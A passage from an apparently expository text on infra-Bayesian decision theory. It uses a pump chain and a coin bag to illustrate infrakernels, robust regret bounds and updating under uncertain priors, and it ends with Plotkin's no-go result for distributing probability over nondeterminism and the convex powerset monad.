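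The pump's behaviour over the next two days depends on three numbers: the chance that it is running tomorrow, the chance that it runs the day after if it is stopped tomorrow, and the chance that it runs the day after if it is running tomorrow. The semidirect product lets Murphy pick any point in the box [0.1, 0.3] × [0.1, 0.3] × [0.6, 0.8]. A fixed chain has to use the same restart chance on both days, so it allows only the slice of the box where the first two numbers are equal.

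Decision theorists call a set of distributions rectangular if any allowed first step can be combined with any allowed continuation. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the term in 2003 for decision makers with several priors, and Garud Iyengar applied it to robust Markov decision processes in 2005. In these processes, a set of possible transition kernels or reward functions represents the uncertainty, and the decision maker looks for a policy that does well against the worst of them (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). Rectangularity makes it possible to solve such a problem backwards, one step at a time.

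Rectangularity matters when Murphy gains by changing his choice, as with "0, then 1". The discounted income from a stopped pump is worth 2/15 under either reading, because every day Murphy wants the pump to have the lowest chance of running.

It also limits what the owner can learn. If p is fixed, the owner can learn it from a long record of restarts, but if Murphy chooses anew every day, tomorrow's chance can still be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 after a thousand days with a restart rate of 0.3. An owner who believes in a fixed chain can still use the infinite product by including p and the corresponding chance for a running pump in the state. Murphy picks both numbers before the first day, and each later stage copies them unchanged. The example of the two machines with a hidden switch used the same method.

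### Where the chain settles

Suppose the owner cares only about whether the pump is running on some distant day. We can push the belief through K again and again and forget the earlier states. If the chance of running today is q, then the lowest possible chance for tomorrow is

(1 − q)·0.1 + q·0.6 = 0.1 + 0.5q,

and the highest is 0.3 + 0.5q. A range [l, u] therefore becomes [0.1 + 0.5l, 0.3 + 0.5u]. Starting from a stopped pump, the ranges are:

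- [0.1, 0.3] after one day
- [0.15, 0.45] after two
- [0.175, 0.525] after three

The intervals converge to [0.2, 0.6], which K leaves unchanged. Starting from a running pump gives [0.6, 0.8], [0.4, 0.7], [0.3, 0.65] and so on, which converge to the same limit.

Kosoy and Appel prove a general theorem about such limits. Let X be a Polish space with a complete metric in which no two points are more than 1 apart, and let K be a crisp infrakernel from X to itself. Suppose there is a number c < 1 such that, for all x and x′ in X,

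d_H(K(x), K(x′)) ≤ c·d(x, x′).

Then there is exactly one crisp infradistribution s with K∗(s) = s, and repeatedly applying K∗ to any crisp infradistribution leads to it.

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of distributions, which is the greatest distance from any distribution in either set to the nearest one in the other. We measure the distance between two distributions as we did for infradistributions when discussing continuous infrakernels. If the pump's two states are 1 apart, this distance is the difference between the probabilities they give to the pump running. The sets for K(0) and K(1) are [0.1, 0.3] and [0.6, 0.8], which are 0.5 apart, so the contraction factor is c = 0.5. Each day, the distance from each end of the range to its limit halves.

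The theorem resembles Banach's fixed-point theorem, which covers the case where K sends each point to a single point with certainty. Appel points out that deriving Banach's theorem this way would be circular, because the proof of the new theorem already uses Banach's.

A pump that switched state every day with certainty would fail the condition. The two states would stay at distance 1, and a pump that started in state 0 would alternate forever. A pump that never changed state would also fail, and every belief about it would be stationary. For finitely many states, the condition is fairly weak. For any two states and any distribution Murphy can choose in one, he must be able to choose a distribution in the other so that both give a positive chance to some shared outcome. More freedom for Murphy can make this easier to satisfy. If he could pick any chance of running every day, K(0) and K(1)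 would be identical and the range would settle at [0, 1] after one step.

The state space can also be infinite. Suppose a counter goes up by 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and otherwise returns to 0. If we set the distance between any two different numbers to 1, the contraction factor is 0.5, because at least half of the probability goes to 0 from every number. In the stationary belief, the probability that the counter is at n or higher lies between 0.2ⁿ and 0.5ⁿ, since this happens exactly when the counter has gone up on each of the last n steps.

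Individual distributions in the stationary set need not be stationary themselves. If the pump's chance of running is 0.2 today, tomorrow's can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and Murphy can keep varying it forever within [0.2, 0.6]. An unknown but fixed chain gives the same limits. If its restart chance is p and its chance of staying on is r, its long-run chance of running is p/(p + 1 − r), which ranges from 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The two readings therefore allow the same chances on a single distant day, but different distributions over sequences of days.

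### Actions and hidden states

So far the owner has only watched the pump. Kosoy and Appel add decisions with an infra-MDP, a version of a Markov decision process that uses infradistributions. It consists of a Polish space S of states, a Polish space A of actions, an initial infradistribution over S, and a crisp infrakernel from S×A to S. A policy chooses the actions, and the infinite product gives a belief about the entire history.

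Let the owner send a crew whenever the pump is stopped, which makes the chance of running the next day exactly 0.5. Without a crew, the value from a stopped pump is 2/15. With a crew today and none later, it is

0.5·(½ + ½·7/15) + 0.5·(½·2/15) = 0.4.

Sending the crew is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.4 − 2/15 = 4/15, or about 0.27. An owner who replaced the ranges with their midpoints, 0.2 and 0.7, would pay at most 0.2. An owner who plans for the worst case would pay more because the crew removes Murphy's influence over the restart.

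The calculation relies on crispness. Suppose instead that Murphy could pay a fee of 0.02 on any day to reduce a stopped pump's restart chance from 0.1 to 0. The kernel would still be C-additive, but the fee would not shrink with the discounted income. Reducing the chance would lower the owner's expected income by about 0.068 on the first day, 0.033 on the second and 0.017 on the third. Murphy would pay on the first two days but not after that, so the discounted problem would no longer be the same every day.

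If the owner can't see the state, the model is an infra-POMDP ("PO" for "partially observable"). Its infrakernel goes from S×A to S×O and returns the next state together with an observation from a space O. For example, suppose the owner sees only a light that is green with probability 0.9 when the pump is running and with a probability between 0 and 0.2 when it is stopped. If the pump is stopped today and no crew goes out, the chance of a green light tomorrow is between 0.1·0.9 + 0.9·0 = 0.09 and 0.3·0.9 + 0.7·0.2 = 0.41.

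For each policy, the infinite product gives a belief about states, actions and observations, and a projection removes the hidden states. This defines a function from policies to beliefs about what the player will do and see, which Kosoy and Appel call a belief function. They prove that the belief function is causal if the transition kernel is crisp and meets the niceness conditions. Roughly, causal means that the environment can react to the player's actions but not to the policy itself. Their later work also allows kernels that are not crisp, and then the environment can depend on the player's behaviour in less ordinary ways.

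### Learning when Murphy can change his mind

A learner doesn't know the kernel in advance. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner with a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a crisp infradistribution over outcomes to every action. A hypothesis is true if, in every round and after any history, the actual distribution of outcomes lies in the set it assigns to the learner's action. Nature can therefore choose a different distribution in each round, and its choice can depend on the learner's past actions. For a fixed policy, a repeated semidirect product gives the set of distributions over histories that a hypothesis permits.

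Appel and Kosoy measure success by regret, which is the total reward that the best action guarantees over all rounds under a true hypothesis, minus the total reward the learner can expect. Comparing the learner with the best policy in hindsight would be too demanding, because that kind of regret is known from an earlier result to be exponential in episode length for some robust Markov decision processes. If several hypotheses are true, low regret on all of them means that the learner does at least about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. For example, if restart ranges of [0.1, 0.3] and [0.2, 0.3] are both correct, the learner benefits from the narrower one.

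One of their results concerns robust decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. They treat each episode as a single round in which the learner's action is a whole policy and the outcome is the complete trajectory. To do this, they collect every distribution over trajectories that nature can produce by choosing from the kernel at each step, with the history in view. This is a folded chain of kernels. Over T episodes, their algorithm has a regret of at most

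H·√(S³AT),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H²·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Looking only at the dependence on T, the regret per episode after a million episodes shrinks by a factor of 1,000 under the new bound and by 100 under the old one. The comparison isn't entirely like for like. The new result assumes that nature has some way of behaving that holds the expected remaining reward to at most 1 from every point in an episode, and this accounts for one of the factors of H.

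In the proof, Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a simpler one, so the learner doesn't have to identify the full kernel. The simpler hypothesis specifies one recommended action for each state and step, and gives a lower bound for that action on the expected sum of the immediate reward and some function of the next state. It allows any outcome for the other actions. The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and low regret on it implies low regret on the original.

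The pump shows why so little information can be enough. For a stopped pump without a crew, the inequality

μ(½y + ½V(y)) ≥ 2/15

holds exactly when the chance of running tomorrow is at least 0.1. It says nothing about the upper limit of 0.3, which doesn't affect the guaranteed income.

The algorithm is not computationally efficient. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret proportional to √T, with a factor polynomial in H, S and A. A polynomial-time method exists for learning zero-sum games, but it requires the player to see the opponent's actions. The pump's owner would have to see which restart chance Murphy chose each day, but the record shows only whether the pump restarted.

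Aryal and colleagues implemented an agent that does not use chains of kernels. It handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and builds its beliefs from mixtures and infima. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, but an agent for the pump would also need to represent how today's state affects tomorrow's.

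## An uncertain prior: mixing hypotheses and then updating

A bag holds four coins of two types, with at least one of each. Type A lands heads with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.3. A player draws a coin at random and is about to toss it. "The coin is type A" and "the coin is type B" are two hypotheses, and a belief about which one is true is a prior. Here the prior is itself uncertain. The chance of A is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on how many coins of type A the bag holds, and the convex hull of these priors is the whole range [0.25, 0.75]. The belief about the type is therefore

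h(f) = min(0.25f_A + 0.75f_B, 0.75f_A + 0.25f_B),

and each type gives an ordinary belief about the toss:

K(A)(f) = 0.9f_heads + 0.1f_tails,

K(B)(f) = 0.3f_heads + 0.7f_tails.

If the player knew that the bag held two coins of each type, the prior would be a precise distribution ζ, with weight ½ on each hypothesis. Pushing ζ forward along K would give the equal mixture of K(A) and K(B), in which heads has a probability of 0.6. For the uncertain prior, we push h forward instead:

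(K∗(h))(f) = h(λi.K(i)(f)).

The chance of heads then ranges from 0.25·0.9 + 0.75·0.3 = 0.45 to 0.75·0.9 + 0.25·0.3 = 0.75. Kosoy and Appel call this kind of prior an infraprior.

### Updating on heads

The coin lands heads. To update, the player needs a likelihood function L, which gives the probability of the observation under each hypothesis, so L(A) = 0.9 and L(B) = 0.3. The player also needs a payoff g for the branch that did not happen, because the earlier game with two payment schemes showed that ignoring that branch can make a player abandon a good plan. A payoff f after heads and g after tails is worth L(x)f(x) + (1 − L(x))g(x) under hypothesis x. The updated belief is

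(h|L, g)(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

The subtraction makes the payoff 0 worth 0, and the division makes the payoff 1 worth 1. On an infinite space, L must be continuous, since otherwise h would not be defined on these payoffs.

For a precise belief μ the terms in g cancel, which leaves μ(Lf)/μ(L), or Bayes' rule. Murphy's freedom to choose the prior prevents this cancellation. His two extreme priors give the following probabilities:

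| Prior for A | Heads and A | Heads and B | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

With g = 0, the denominator is the lowest chance of heads, 0.45, and the updated belief is

h₀(f) = min(½f_A + ½f_B, (3/2)f_A + (1/6)f_B).

With g = 1, the denominator is the highest chance of heads, 0.75. The payoff for tails contributes 0.55 under the first prior and 0.25 under the second, and subtracting 0.25 from both leaves the first with a reward of 0.3. After the division,

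h₁(f) = min(0.3f_A + 0.3f_B + 0.4, 0.9f_A + 0.1f_B).

A third method is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. The prior of 0.25 gives A a posterior probability of 0.225/0.45 = 0.5, and the prior of 0.75 gives it 0.675/0.75 = 0.9, so A's posterior probability lies in [0.5, 0.9]. The next table compares the lower probabilities, which are the values of tickets that pay 1 if the hypothesis is true.

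| Method | Ticket on A | Ticket on B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for each prior | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Update with g = 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Update with g = ½ | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Update with g = 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

### Where the differences come from

Bayes' rule divides each prior's row by that prior's own probability of heads. The infra-Bayesian update divides both rows by the same number, so a prior that assigned heads a higher probability keeps a greater total weight.

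With g = 0, the update values the ticket on A as Bayes' theorem does, because the prior that is worst for that ticket also gives heads its lowest chance, 0.45, which is the number the update divides by. For the ticket on B, Murphy prefers the prior of 0.75. The update divides that prior's 0.075 by 0.45 instead of by its own chance of heads, 0.75, so the result is 1/6 instead of 0.1. A player offered either the ticket on B or a sure 0.15 should therefore take the ticket under the g = 0 update and the sure payment under the prior-by-prior method. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal introduction to the theory, however, describes the g = 0 rule as basically Bayes' theorem for each prior, apart from a shared scaling factor that makes little difference.

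With g = 1, the ticket on B has the same value as under Bayes, because the prior of 0.75 now sets the scale. The ticket on A is worth more than under Bayes, because the prior of 0.25 is now a worse choice for Murphy. It makes tails more likely, and the player does well on tails. After rescaling, this adds 0.4 to the ticket's value under that prior, which becomes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

The payoff g therefore describes the player's situation, and the right choice after heads depends on what tails would have paid. Suppose tails pays 1, and the player must choose between the ticket on A and a sure 0.6 if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, planning to take the ticket is worth min(0.225 + 0.55, 0.675 + 0.25) = 0.775. Planning to take the sure payment is worth only 0.6·0.75 + 0.25 = 0.7, because Murphy then makes heads as likely as possible. The ticket is still better after heads under the g = 1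 update, where it is worth 0.7 against 0.6. A player who updated each prior separately would value the ticket at 0.5 and switch to the sure payment.

If tails pays nothing, the ticket is worth 0.225 before the toss and the sure payment is worth 0.6·0.45 = 0.27. The sure payment is also better under the g = 0 update, by 0.6 to 0.5. For fixed L and g, the ranking of payoffs after heads always matches the player's earlier ranking of the plans, because the update subtracts one constant from h(Lf + (1 − L)g) and divides by another, positive constant.

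For a player who doesn't care what happens on tails, Appel argues for assigning that branch a value of g = 1 rather than g = 0. With g = 1, Murphy leans towards the priors that made the observation likely, whereas with g = 0 he leans towards those that made it unlikely, so the explanations that fitted worst have the most influence. The choice also affects whether the update exists. If the bag might hold only two-tailed coins, the lowest chance of heads would be 0 and the g = 0 update would divide by 0, whereas the g = 1 update needs only one prior under which heads is possible.

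Successive updates with the same g combine into one. If the same coin lands heads again on a second toss, updating h₀ on that toss gives the same result as updating h once with L(A) = 0.81 and L(B) = 0.09. With g = 0, the ticket on A is then worth 0.75 and the ticket on B is worth 1/12.

### Updating a joint belief

So far the updated belief has covered only the coin's type. To bet on the next toss as well, the player needs a joint belief h⋉K, where K(x) describes both tosses of a coin of type x. Kosoy and Appel's Infra-Disintegration Theorem, named after the disintegration theorem of probability theory, describes how updating changes such a belief.

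Let L and g now depend on both x and y, and write L_x and g_x for the functions of y that remain when x is fixed. Define

α(x) = K(x)(L_x + (1 − L_x)g_x) − K(x)((1 − L_x)g_x),

β(x) = K(x)((1 − L_x)g_x).

The theorem states that (h⋉K)|L, g = h′⋉K′, where

K′(x) = K(x)|L_x, g_x,

h′(f) = [h(αf + β) − h(β)] / [h(α + β) − h(β)].

The update acts on each branch K(x) separately, using that branch's part of L and g. The number α(x) measures how much the payoff after the observation can still matter at x, and for a precise K(x) it is the probability of the observation. The number β(x) is the value that the discarded branch contributes at x. For the coin, α(A) = 0.9 and α(B) = 0.3. With g = 0, both values of β are 0, and with g = 1, β(A) = 0.1 and β(B) = 0.7, which are the chances of tails.

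To see why the formula works, rearrange the update rule inside a single branch, writing f_x for the payoff f with x fixed:

α(x)·K′(x)(f_x) + β(x) = K(x)(L_x f_x + (1 − L_x)g_x).

The update of K(x) subtracted β(x) and divided by α(x). Multiplying by α(x) and adding β(x) reverses both steps, so h is applied to the same payoff function on hypotheses as before the update. Then h′ subtracts and divides once for the belief as a whole.

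After the first toss lands heads, the second toss has a 0.9 chance of heads under K′(A) and a 0.3 chance under K′(B). A ticket on a second head is therefore worth h′(0.9, 0.3), where the entries are the payoffs for A and B. With g = 0, h′ is the belief h₀ found above, so the ticket is worth min(0.45 + 0.15, 1.35 + 0.05) = 0.6. With g = 1, h′ is h₁, so it is worth min(0.27 + 0.09 + 0.4, 0.81 + 0.03) = 0.76.

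The theorem also justifies updating on likelihoods strictly between 0 and 1, even if we accept the update rule only for observations that definitely happened or definitely didn't. We attach a second stage that outputs "seen" with probability L(x) and "not seen" otherwise, update the joint belief on "seen", and project back to x. This gives the general update rule for L.

### When a branch has almost nothing at stake

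If α(x) = 0, K′(x) does not exist, because updating K(x) would require dividing by 0. This is not a problem for payoffs between 0 and 1. By monotonicity, the value in that branch lies between β(x) and α(x) + β(x), which are equal, so it is β(x) whatever the payoff, and the hypothesis drops out.

Kosoy and Appel state the theorem for every h and K, but with unrestricted payoffs the formula for h′ can fail at such a branch. Suppose a fair coin chooses between type A and type C, and the player knows nothing about C, so Murphy can give it any chance of heads. When g = 0, α(C) = 0 because Murphy can rule out heads for C, so h′ gives C no weight. If the payoff after heads is 0 for A and −1 for C, the formula therefore gives a value of 0. But Murphy can also make C certain to land heads, which makes the joint value −½. Dividing that by 0.45, the lowest chance of heads, gives an updated value of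 −10/9, not 0. The formula does not have this problem if α(x) is positive everywhere.

Even then, K′ may fall slightly short of being an infrakernel. The proof, in *lbit proofs 5 propositions 29 38*, establishes pointwise convergence and shared compact almost-supports where α is positive, but not a shared Lipschitz bound. For example, let hypothesis n put the chance of heads between 2⁻ⁿ and ½, for n = 1, 2, 3, … After heads, with g = 0, a constant payoff c is worth

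K′(n)(c) = min(c, 2ⁿ⁻¹c),

so the Lipschitz constants grow without limit. The joint belief is still an infradistribution, because h′ first multiplies the payoff at n by α(n) = 2⁻ⁿ, and 2⁻ⁿ·2ⁿ⁻¹ is always ½. A mixture of infinitely many urns worked for the same reason when its weights fell fast enough to offset the growing constants.

### Why a precise prior simplifies the formula

A precise prior ζ is linear, so ζ(αf + β) − ζ(β) = ζ(αf), and similarly for the denominator. Every β disappears:

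h′(f) = ζ(αf)/ζ(α).

We update each hypothesis separately, multiply its old weight ζᵢ by α(i), and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Hypothesis i then has weight ζᵢα(i)/Σ ζⱼα(j). For the bag with two coins of each type, the new weights are 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 for A and 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 for B, whatever g is.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule even when the hypotheses are imprecise, but then α(i) can depend on g. If the player knew only that type A lands heads with probability between 0.8 and 0.9, α(A) would be 0.8 for g = 0 and 0.9 for g = 1.

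With an uncertain prior, Murphy chooses the prior separately each time h appears in the formula. For the ticket on A with g = 1, he chooses 0.25 in h(αf + β), which gives 0.225 + 0.55 = 0.775, and 0.75 in h(β), which gives 0.25. If he had to use 0.25 throughout, the 0.55 would cancel and the result would be 0.225/0.45 = 0.5, as under Bayes' rule. With g = 0 there is no β to cancel, but the numerator and denominator can still use different priors, which is why the ticket on B was worth 0.075/0.45.

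The theorem applies only to joint beliefs that already have the form h⋉K. Appel reported that Kosoy had found conditions under which other joint beliefs can be split this way, but left them for later work.

### What updating does to later stages

The original prior h was crisp, and neither h₀ nor h₁ is. In h₀, Murphy's second option has a total weight of 3/2 + 1/6 = 5/3, so a constant payoff of −1 is worth

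h₀(−1) = min(−1, −5/3) = −5/3.

The extra weight arises because heads has a chance of 0.75 under one prior, 5/3 of the 0.45 that sets the scale. A loss that follows heads is correspondingly worse under that prior. Constant gains keep their value because, for them, Murphy prefers the option with total weight 1.

The g = 1 update also fails to preserve constants, since it gives a constant payoff of −1 the value −1 but gives a constant payoff of 2 the value min(1.6, 2) = 1.6. In general, an update with g = 0 preserves homogeneity and one with g = 1 preserves cohomogeneity, but neither preserves C-additivity, which the projection of a product depends on.

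Like the Double weight belief about the train, h₀ therefore magnifies losses on an unrelated fair coin when the two are combined in a direct product. A bet that loses 1 if the coin lands heads should be worth −½, but after projection it is worth −5/6, whichever belief comes first in the product. Ten successive stages of h₀ would turn a constant loss of 1 into a loss of about 165, and an infinite chain would have no limit.

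The same problem can arise in the kernel. Suppose again that type A lands heads with probability between 0.8 and 0.9. After heads, with g = 0, K′(A) gives a constant payoff c the value min(c, 9c/8). If we project the updated joint belief to the coin's type, a loss of 1 under type A becomes a loss of 9/8 before h′ is applied, so the projection is no longer h′.

An updated belief can still begin an infinite chain, because only the kernels after it have to be C-additive. The pump's owner can update on a green light today and then attach the same crisp kernels for the days ahead. An updated belief can also be a later stage if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, because the infinite product then requires a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 instead of C-additivity. The belief h₁ meets this condition, since its options have total weights of 0.6 and 1, but h₀ does not.

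## A fair coin and a free choice: the missing distributive law and convex sets

A fair coin decides which of two choices Murphy gets. On heads he picks a or b, and on tails he picks c or d. A payoff f is therefore worth

½·min(f_a, f_b) + ½·min(f_c, f_d).

An infradistribution can express this belief directly because it holds probabilities and free choices in a single object. Computer scientists faced the same problem but started with two separate objects. They used distributions to describe programs that toss coins, and sets for programs that leave a choice open, such as which of two processes runs next. For programs that do both, they hoped to combine the corresponding monads by a standard method called a distributive law. No distributive law exists for this pair, and the search for a substitute leads to convex sets of distributions.

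### What a distributive law would have to do

Let PX be the set of nonempty finite subsets of X. P is a monad. A function on outcomes acts on each member of a set, the unit sends x to {x}, and the multiplication takes the union of a set of sets. As before, Δ is the monad of distributions. An element of ΔPX is a distribution over sets, such as the coin that decides between {a, b} and {c, d}. An element of PΔX is a set of distributions, such as the options from which Murphy picks.

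For sets of distributions to form a monad, we have to be able to flatten the elements of PΔPΔX. If the layers came in the order PPΔΔX, this would be easy, because we could merge the sets by union and the distributions by averaging. A distributive law puts them in that order. It consists of a function

swap: ΔPX → PΔX

for every set X. Relabelling outcomes before the swap must give the same result as relabelling them afterwards, a property called naturality. The mathematician Jon Beck showed in 1969 that the combined construction is a monad if swap also meets four equations:

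1. Certainty about a set A becomes the set of certainties about its members: swap(δ_A) = {δₓ, with x in A}.
2. If every set has only one member, no choice remains. A distribution that gives each {xᵢ} probability pᵢ becomes a set with a single member, the distribution that gives each xᵢ probability pᵢ.
3. Averaging two rounds of chance into one gives the same result before the swap as after it.
4. Merging two rounds of free choice into one gives the same result before the swap as after it.

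The swap turns "toss the coin, then choose" into "choose a plan for both sides of the coin, then toss it". This suggests an obvious rule: pick one outcome from each set that has positive probability, and average the picks. For the coin between {a, b} and {c, d}, the rule returns Murphy's four plans,

{½a + ½c, ½a + ½d, ½b + ½c, ½b + ½d},

where ½a + ½c is the distribution that gives a and c probability ½ each.

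The rule satisfies equations 1 and 2, but it isn't natural. Suppose we relabel c as a and d as b. If we relabel after the swap, the four plans become a, b and ½a + ½b. If we relabel before it, both sides of the coin lead to {a, b}, so {a, b} is certain and the rule returns only a and b.

### Plotkin's argument

Varacca and Winskel proved in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism* that every other rule fails too, using an argument credited to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. They worked with weights that need not sum to 1. Zwart and Marsden restated the argument for probability distributions in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (2020), as follows.

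Write Ξ for the fair coin between {a, b} and {c, d}. Suppose that a distributive law exists, and let S = swap(Ξ). We don't know which distributions S contains, but we can find out by relabelling the outcomes in three ways:

| Map | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | a | b | a | b |
| g₂ | a | b | b | a |
| g₃ | a | a | b | b |

Under g₁, both sides of the coin offer {a, b}, so Ξ becomes certainty about {a, b}. By equation 1, the swap turns this into {δ_a, δ_b}. By naturality, pushing the members of S forward along g₁ must give the same set. Every distribution in S therefore puts all its weight on either {a, c} or {b, d}.

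Under g₂, the choice after tails is {b, a}, the same set as {a, b}, so Ξ again becomes certainty about {a, b}. By the same reasoning, every distribution in S puts all its weight on {a, d} or all its weight on {b, c}. A distribution that meets both restrictions puts all its weight on a single outcome since, for example, {a, c} and {a, d} have only a in common.

The map g₃ leaves only one outcome on each side of the coin, so it turns Ξ into a fair coin between {a} and {b}. By equation 2, the swap turns this into the set whose only member is ½a + ½b. Some distribution in S must therefore become ½a + ½b when we push it forward along g₃. But every distribution in S puts all its probability on a single outcome, and so does its pushforward. So no distributive law from ΔP to PΔ exists.

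The argument never uses equations 3 and 4, so relaxing the conditions on nested choices would not make a swap possible. Zwart and Marsden report that Dahlqvist and Neves showed that PΔ has no monad structure at all, not even one that does not come from a swap.

### The opposite direction

A swap from PΔ to ΔP would instead turn a set of distributions into a distribution over sets. Varacca (2003), in *Probability, Nondeterminism and Concurrency*, stated without proof that this is impossible too, and Zwart and Marsden proved it. We can see why using the same three maps.

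Under both g₁ and g₂, the two members of the set {½a + ½b, ½c + ½d} become the same fair coin, so the unit law for sets requires the result to be a fair coin between {a} and {b}. Together, these two requirements mean that every set to which the swap gives positive probability, when applied to the original set, has just one member. Under g₃, the original set becomes {δ_a, δ_b}, a free choice between two certainties, and the unit law for distributions requires the result to be certainty about {a, b}. This is a contradiction, because relabelling can't turn a set with one member into {a, b}.

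Zwart and Marsden derived both results from a theorem about equations. We can describe P by a binary operation ⊔, where x ⊔ y is a free choice between x and y. We can describe Δ by binary operations +ₚ, where x +ₚ y gives x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p. Both ⊔ and the fair coin +½ are commutative, since exchanging x and y changes nothing, and idempotent, since combining x with itself gives x.

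In the theorem, one monad has a binary operation u that is commutative and idempotent, and the other has a binary operation v that is idempotent. Three conditions limit which variables can appear in equal expressions:

- An expression equal to u(x, y) contains no variables other than x and y.
- In the monad with v, an expression equal to x contains no variable other than x.
- An expression equal to v(x, y) contains at least two variables.

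Then no distributive law can move v inside u. Sets and distributions can each play either role, so this rules out four combinations: ΔP to PΔ, PΔ to ΔP, PP to PP and ΔΔ to ΔΔ. The result for two layers of distributions was new, but Klin and Salamanca had already corrected a published claim that a law existed for two layers of sets.

Idempotence alone does not always prevent a distributive law. In the reader monad, an operation x∗y gives x if a switch is in position 0 and y if it is in position 1. It satisfies x∗x = x and (w∗x)∗(y∗z) = w∗z, because the switch stays in the same position each time it is read. The hidden switch behind the two slot machines worked the same way. The reader monad has no commutative operation of the kind the theorem requires, and it does distribute over itself.

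### Why combining a set with itself causes trouble

Idempotence means that tossing a coin to choose between two identical options is the same as not tossing it. As Varacca and Winskel put it, this assumes that the coin is always flipped behind one's back.

Now extend the coin to sets by taking one outcome from each and averaging, as in the weighted sums for urns. With the same set on both sides,

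½{a, b} + ½{a, b} = {a, ½a + ½b, b}.

The two copies of the set let Murphy choose a on heads and b on tails, so the result contains the even mixture of a and b and isn't {a, b}.

N. D. Gautam proved in 1957 that an equation still holds after this kind of extension to sets exactly when each variable occurs at most once on each side. Commutativity and associativity meet this condition, but x +ₚ x = x doesn't, because x occurs twice on the left.

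*Monads and Distributive Laws in Substructural Contexts (Extended Version)* (Fujii, Montacute and Hasuo, 2026) traces this to the rules for handling variables. An equation may reorder its variables, leave some out, or use one more than once. For distributions and nonempty sets, only repetition causes difficulty, because making a choice once and copying the result differs from choosing twice. With the set {a, b}, copying gives only the pairs (a, a) and (b, b), while choosing twice also gives (a, b) and (b, a).

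Fujii and colleagues compare two repairs. One changes the distributions so that a coin flip between two copies of a set no longer counts as that set. The other changes the sets so that the weighted sum of two copies is the original set.

### Keeping a record of the toss

Varacca and Winskel give up idempotence. Their indexed valuations are finite lists of outcomes with nonnegative weights, in which order doesn't matter but repetitions do, so two entries (a, ½) are different from a single entry (a, 1). Algebraically, they drop the equation px + qx = (p + q)x and keep the others.

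Flattening multiplies weights but never merges entries. The traveller who trusted forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1 equally now gets a list of four entries instead of a single 0.3 chance of rain: rain with weight 0.25, dry with 0.25, rain with 0.05 and dry with 0.45.

In every remaining equation, each variable occurs at most once on each side, so Gautam's theorem applies and a distributive law exists. Plotkin's argument fails at g₁ because a coin with {a, b} on both sides is now different from certainty about {a, b}, so equation 1 does not apply to it. The swap returns three lists: a twice, b twice, and a and b once each, with every entry weighted ½.

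The extra information matters if the scheduler, the part of a system that resolves the open choices, cannot toss coins. Compare a program that lets the scheduler choose a or b with one that first tosses a fair coin and ignores the result. A deterministic scheduler can produce only a or b in the first program, but in the second it can base its choice on the coin and produce ½a + ½b. A scheduler with its own coins can produce every mixture of a and b in both programs. Varacca and Winskel proved that indexed valuations match the behaviour of a simple programming language under deterministic schedulers, while convex sets match it under probabilistic ones. Varacca also built a version of indexed valuations for domain theory, the standard setting for programs that may run forever.

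For the opposite swap, we can change the sets instead and count repeated members. A set that records how many copies of each member it has is a multiset. Jacobs (2021), in *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets*, studied a distributive law that turns a multiset of distributions into a distribution over multisets. It draws one outcome from each distribution independently. Two fair coins between a and b become

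¼[a, a] + ½[a, b] + ¼[b, b],

where the brackets denote multisets. With ordinary sets, the two identical coins would merge into one before the draw.

Fujii and colleagues obtain both repairs from one construction, which removes the equations that depend on using a variable more than once. It turns distributions with unrestricted weights into indexed valuations, and finite sets into multisets. Their method also produces a law that swaps indexed valuations with distributions. They suggest using this law to repair a recent semantics for Markov decision processes, whose swap of two layers of ordinary distributions lacked naturality.

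### Closing under mixtures

For worst-case expectations, we can keep idempotence at no cost, since adding mixtures of Murphy's options never changes the value of a payoff. Sets that contain all their mixtures also behave correctly when we combine them with themselves. If A is convex, then

pA + (1 − p)A = A

for every p between 0 and 1. The left side contains every member of A, since we can pick the same member twice, and convexity keeps every other combination inside A.

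The convex powerset monad uses only such sets. Mio and Vignudelli (2020), in *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability*, define it in this way:

- CX is the set of nonempty convex sets of distributions over X that are convex hulls of finitely many distributions, each with finite support.
- A function g from X to Y acts on such a set by pushing every distribution in it forward along g.
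- The unit sends x to {δₓ}.
- The multiplication takes a convex set 𝒮 of distributions over CX and returns

flat(𝒮) = the union, over all Q in 𝒮, of {Σ Q(S)·μ_S, with μ_S in S}.

Here Q is a distribution over convex sets S, and the set in braces is the mixture of those sets with weights Q(S), as with the urns. The union over Q lets Murphy also choose the weights.

For example, let A be the set of all distributions on {a, b} and B the set of all distributions on {c, d}. Suppose we no longer know that the coin deciding between them is fair, only that it selects A with probability between ¼ and ½. Then 𝒮 consists of the distributions Q with Q(A) = t and Q(B) = 1 − t, for t in that range.

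For a fixed t, flattening gives every distribution with total weight t on {a, b} and 1 − t on {c, d}. At t = ½, these distributions form a square whose corners are the four plans from the original case. At t = ¼, they form a rectangle with corners ¼a + ¾c, ¼a + ¾d, ¼b + ¾c and ¼b + ¾d. The union over all t is the convex hull of the eight corners.

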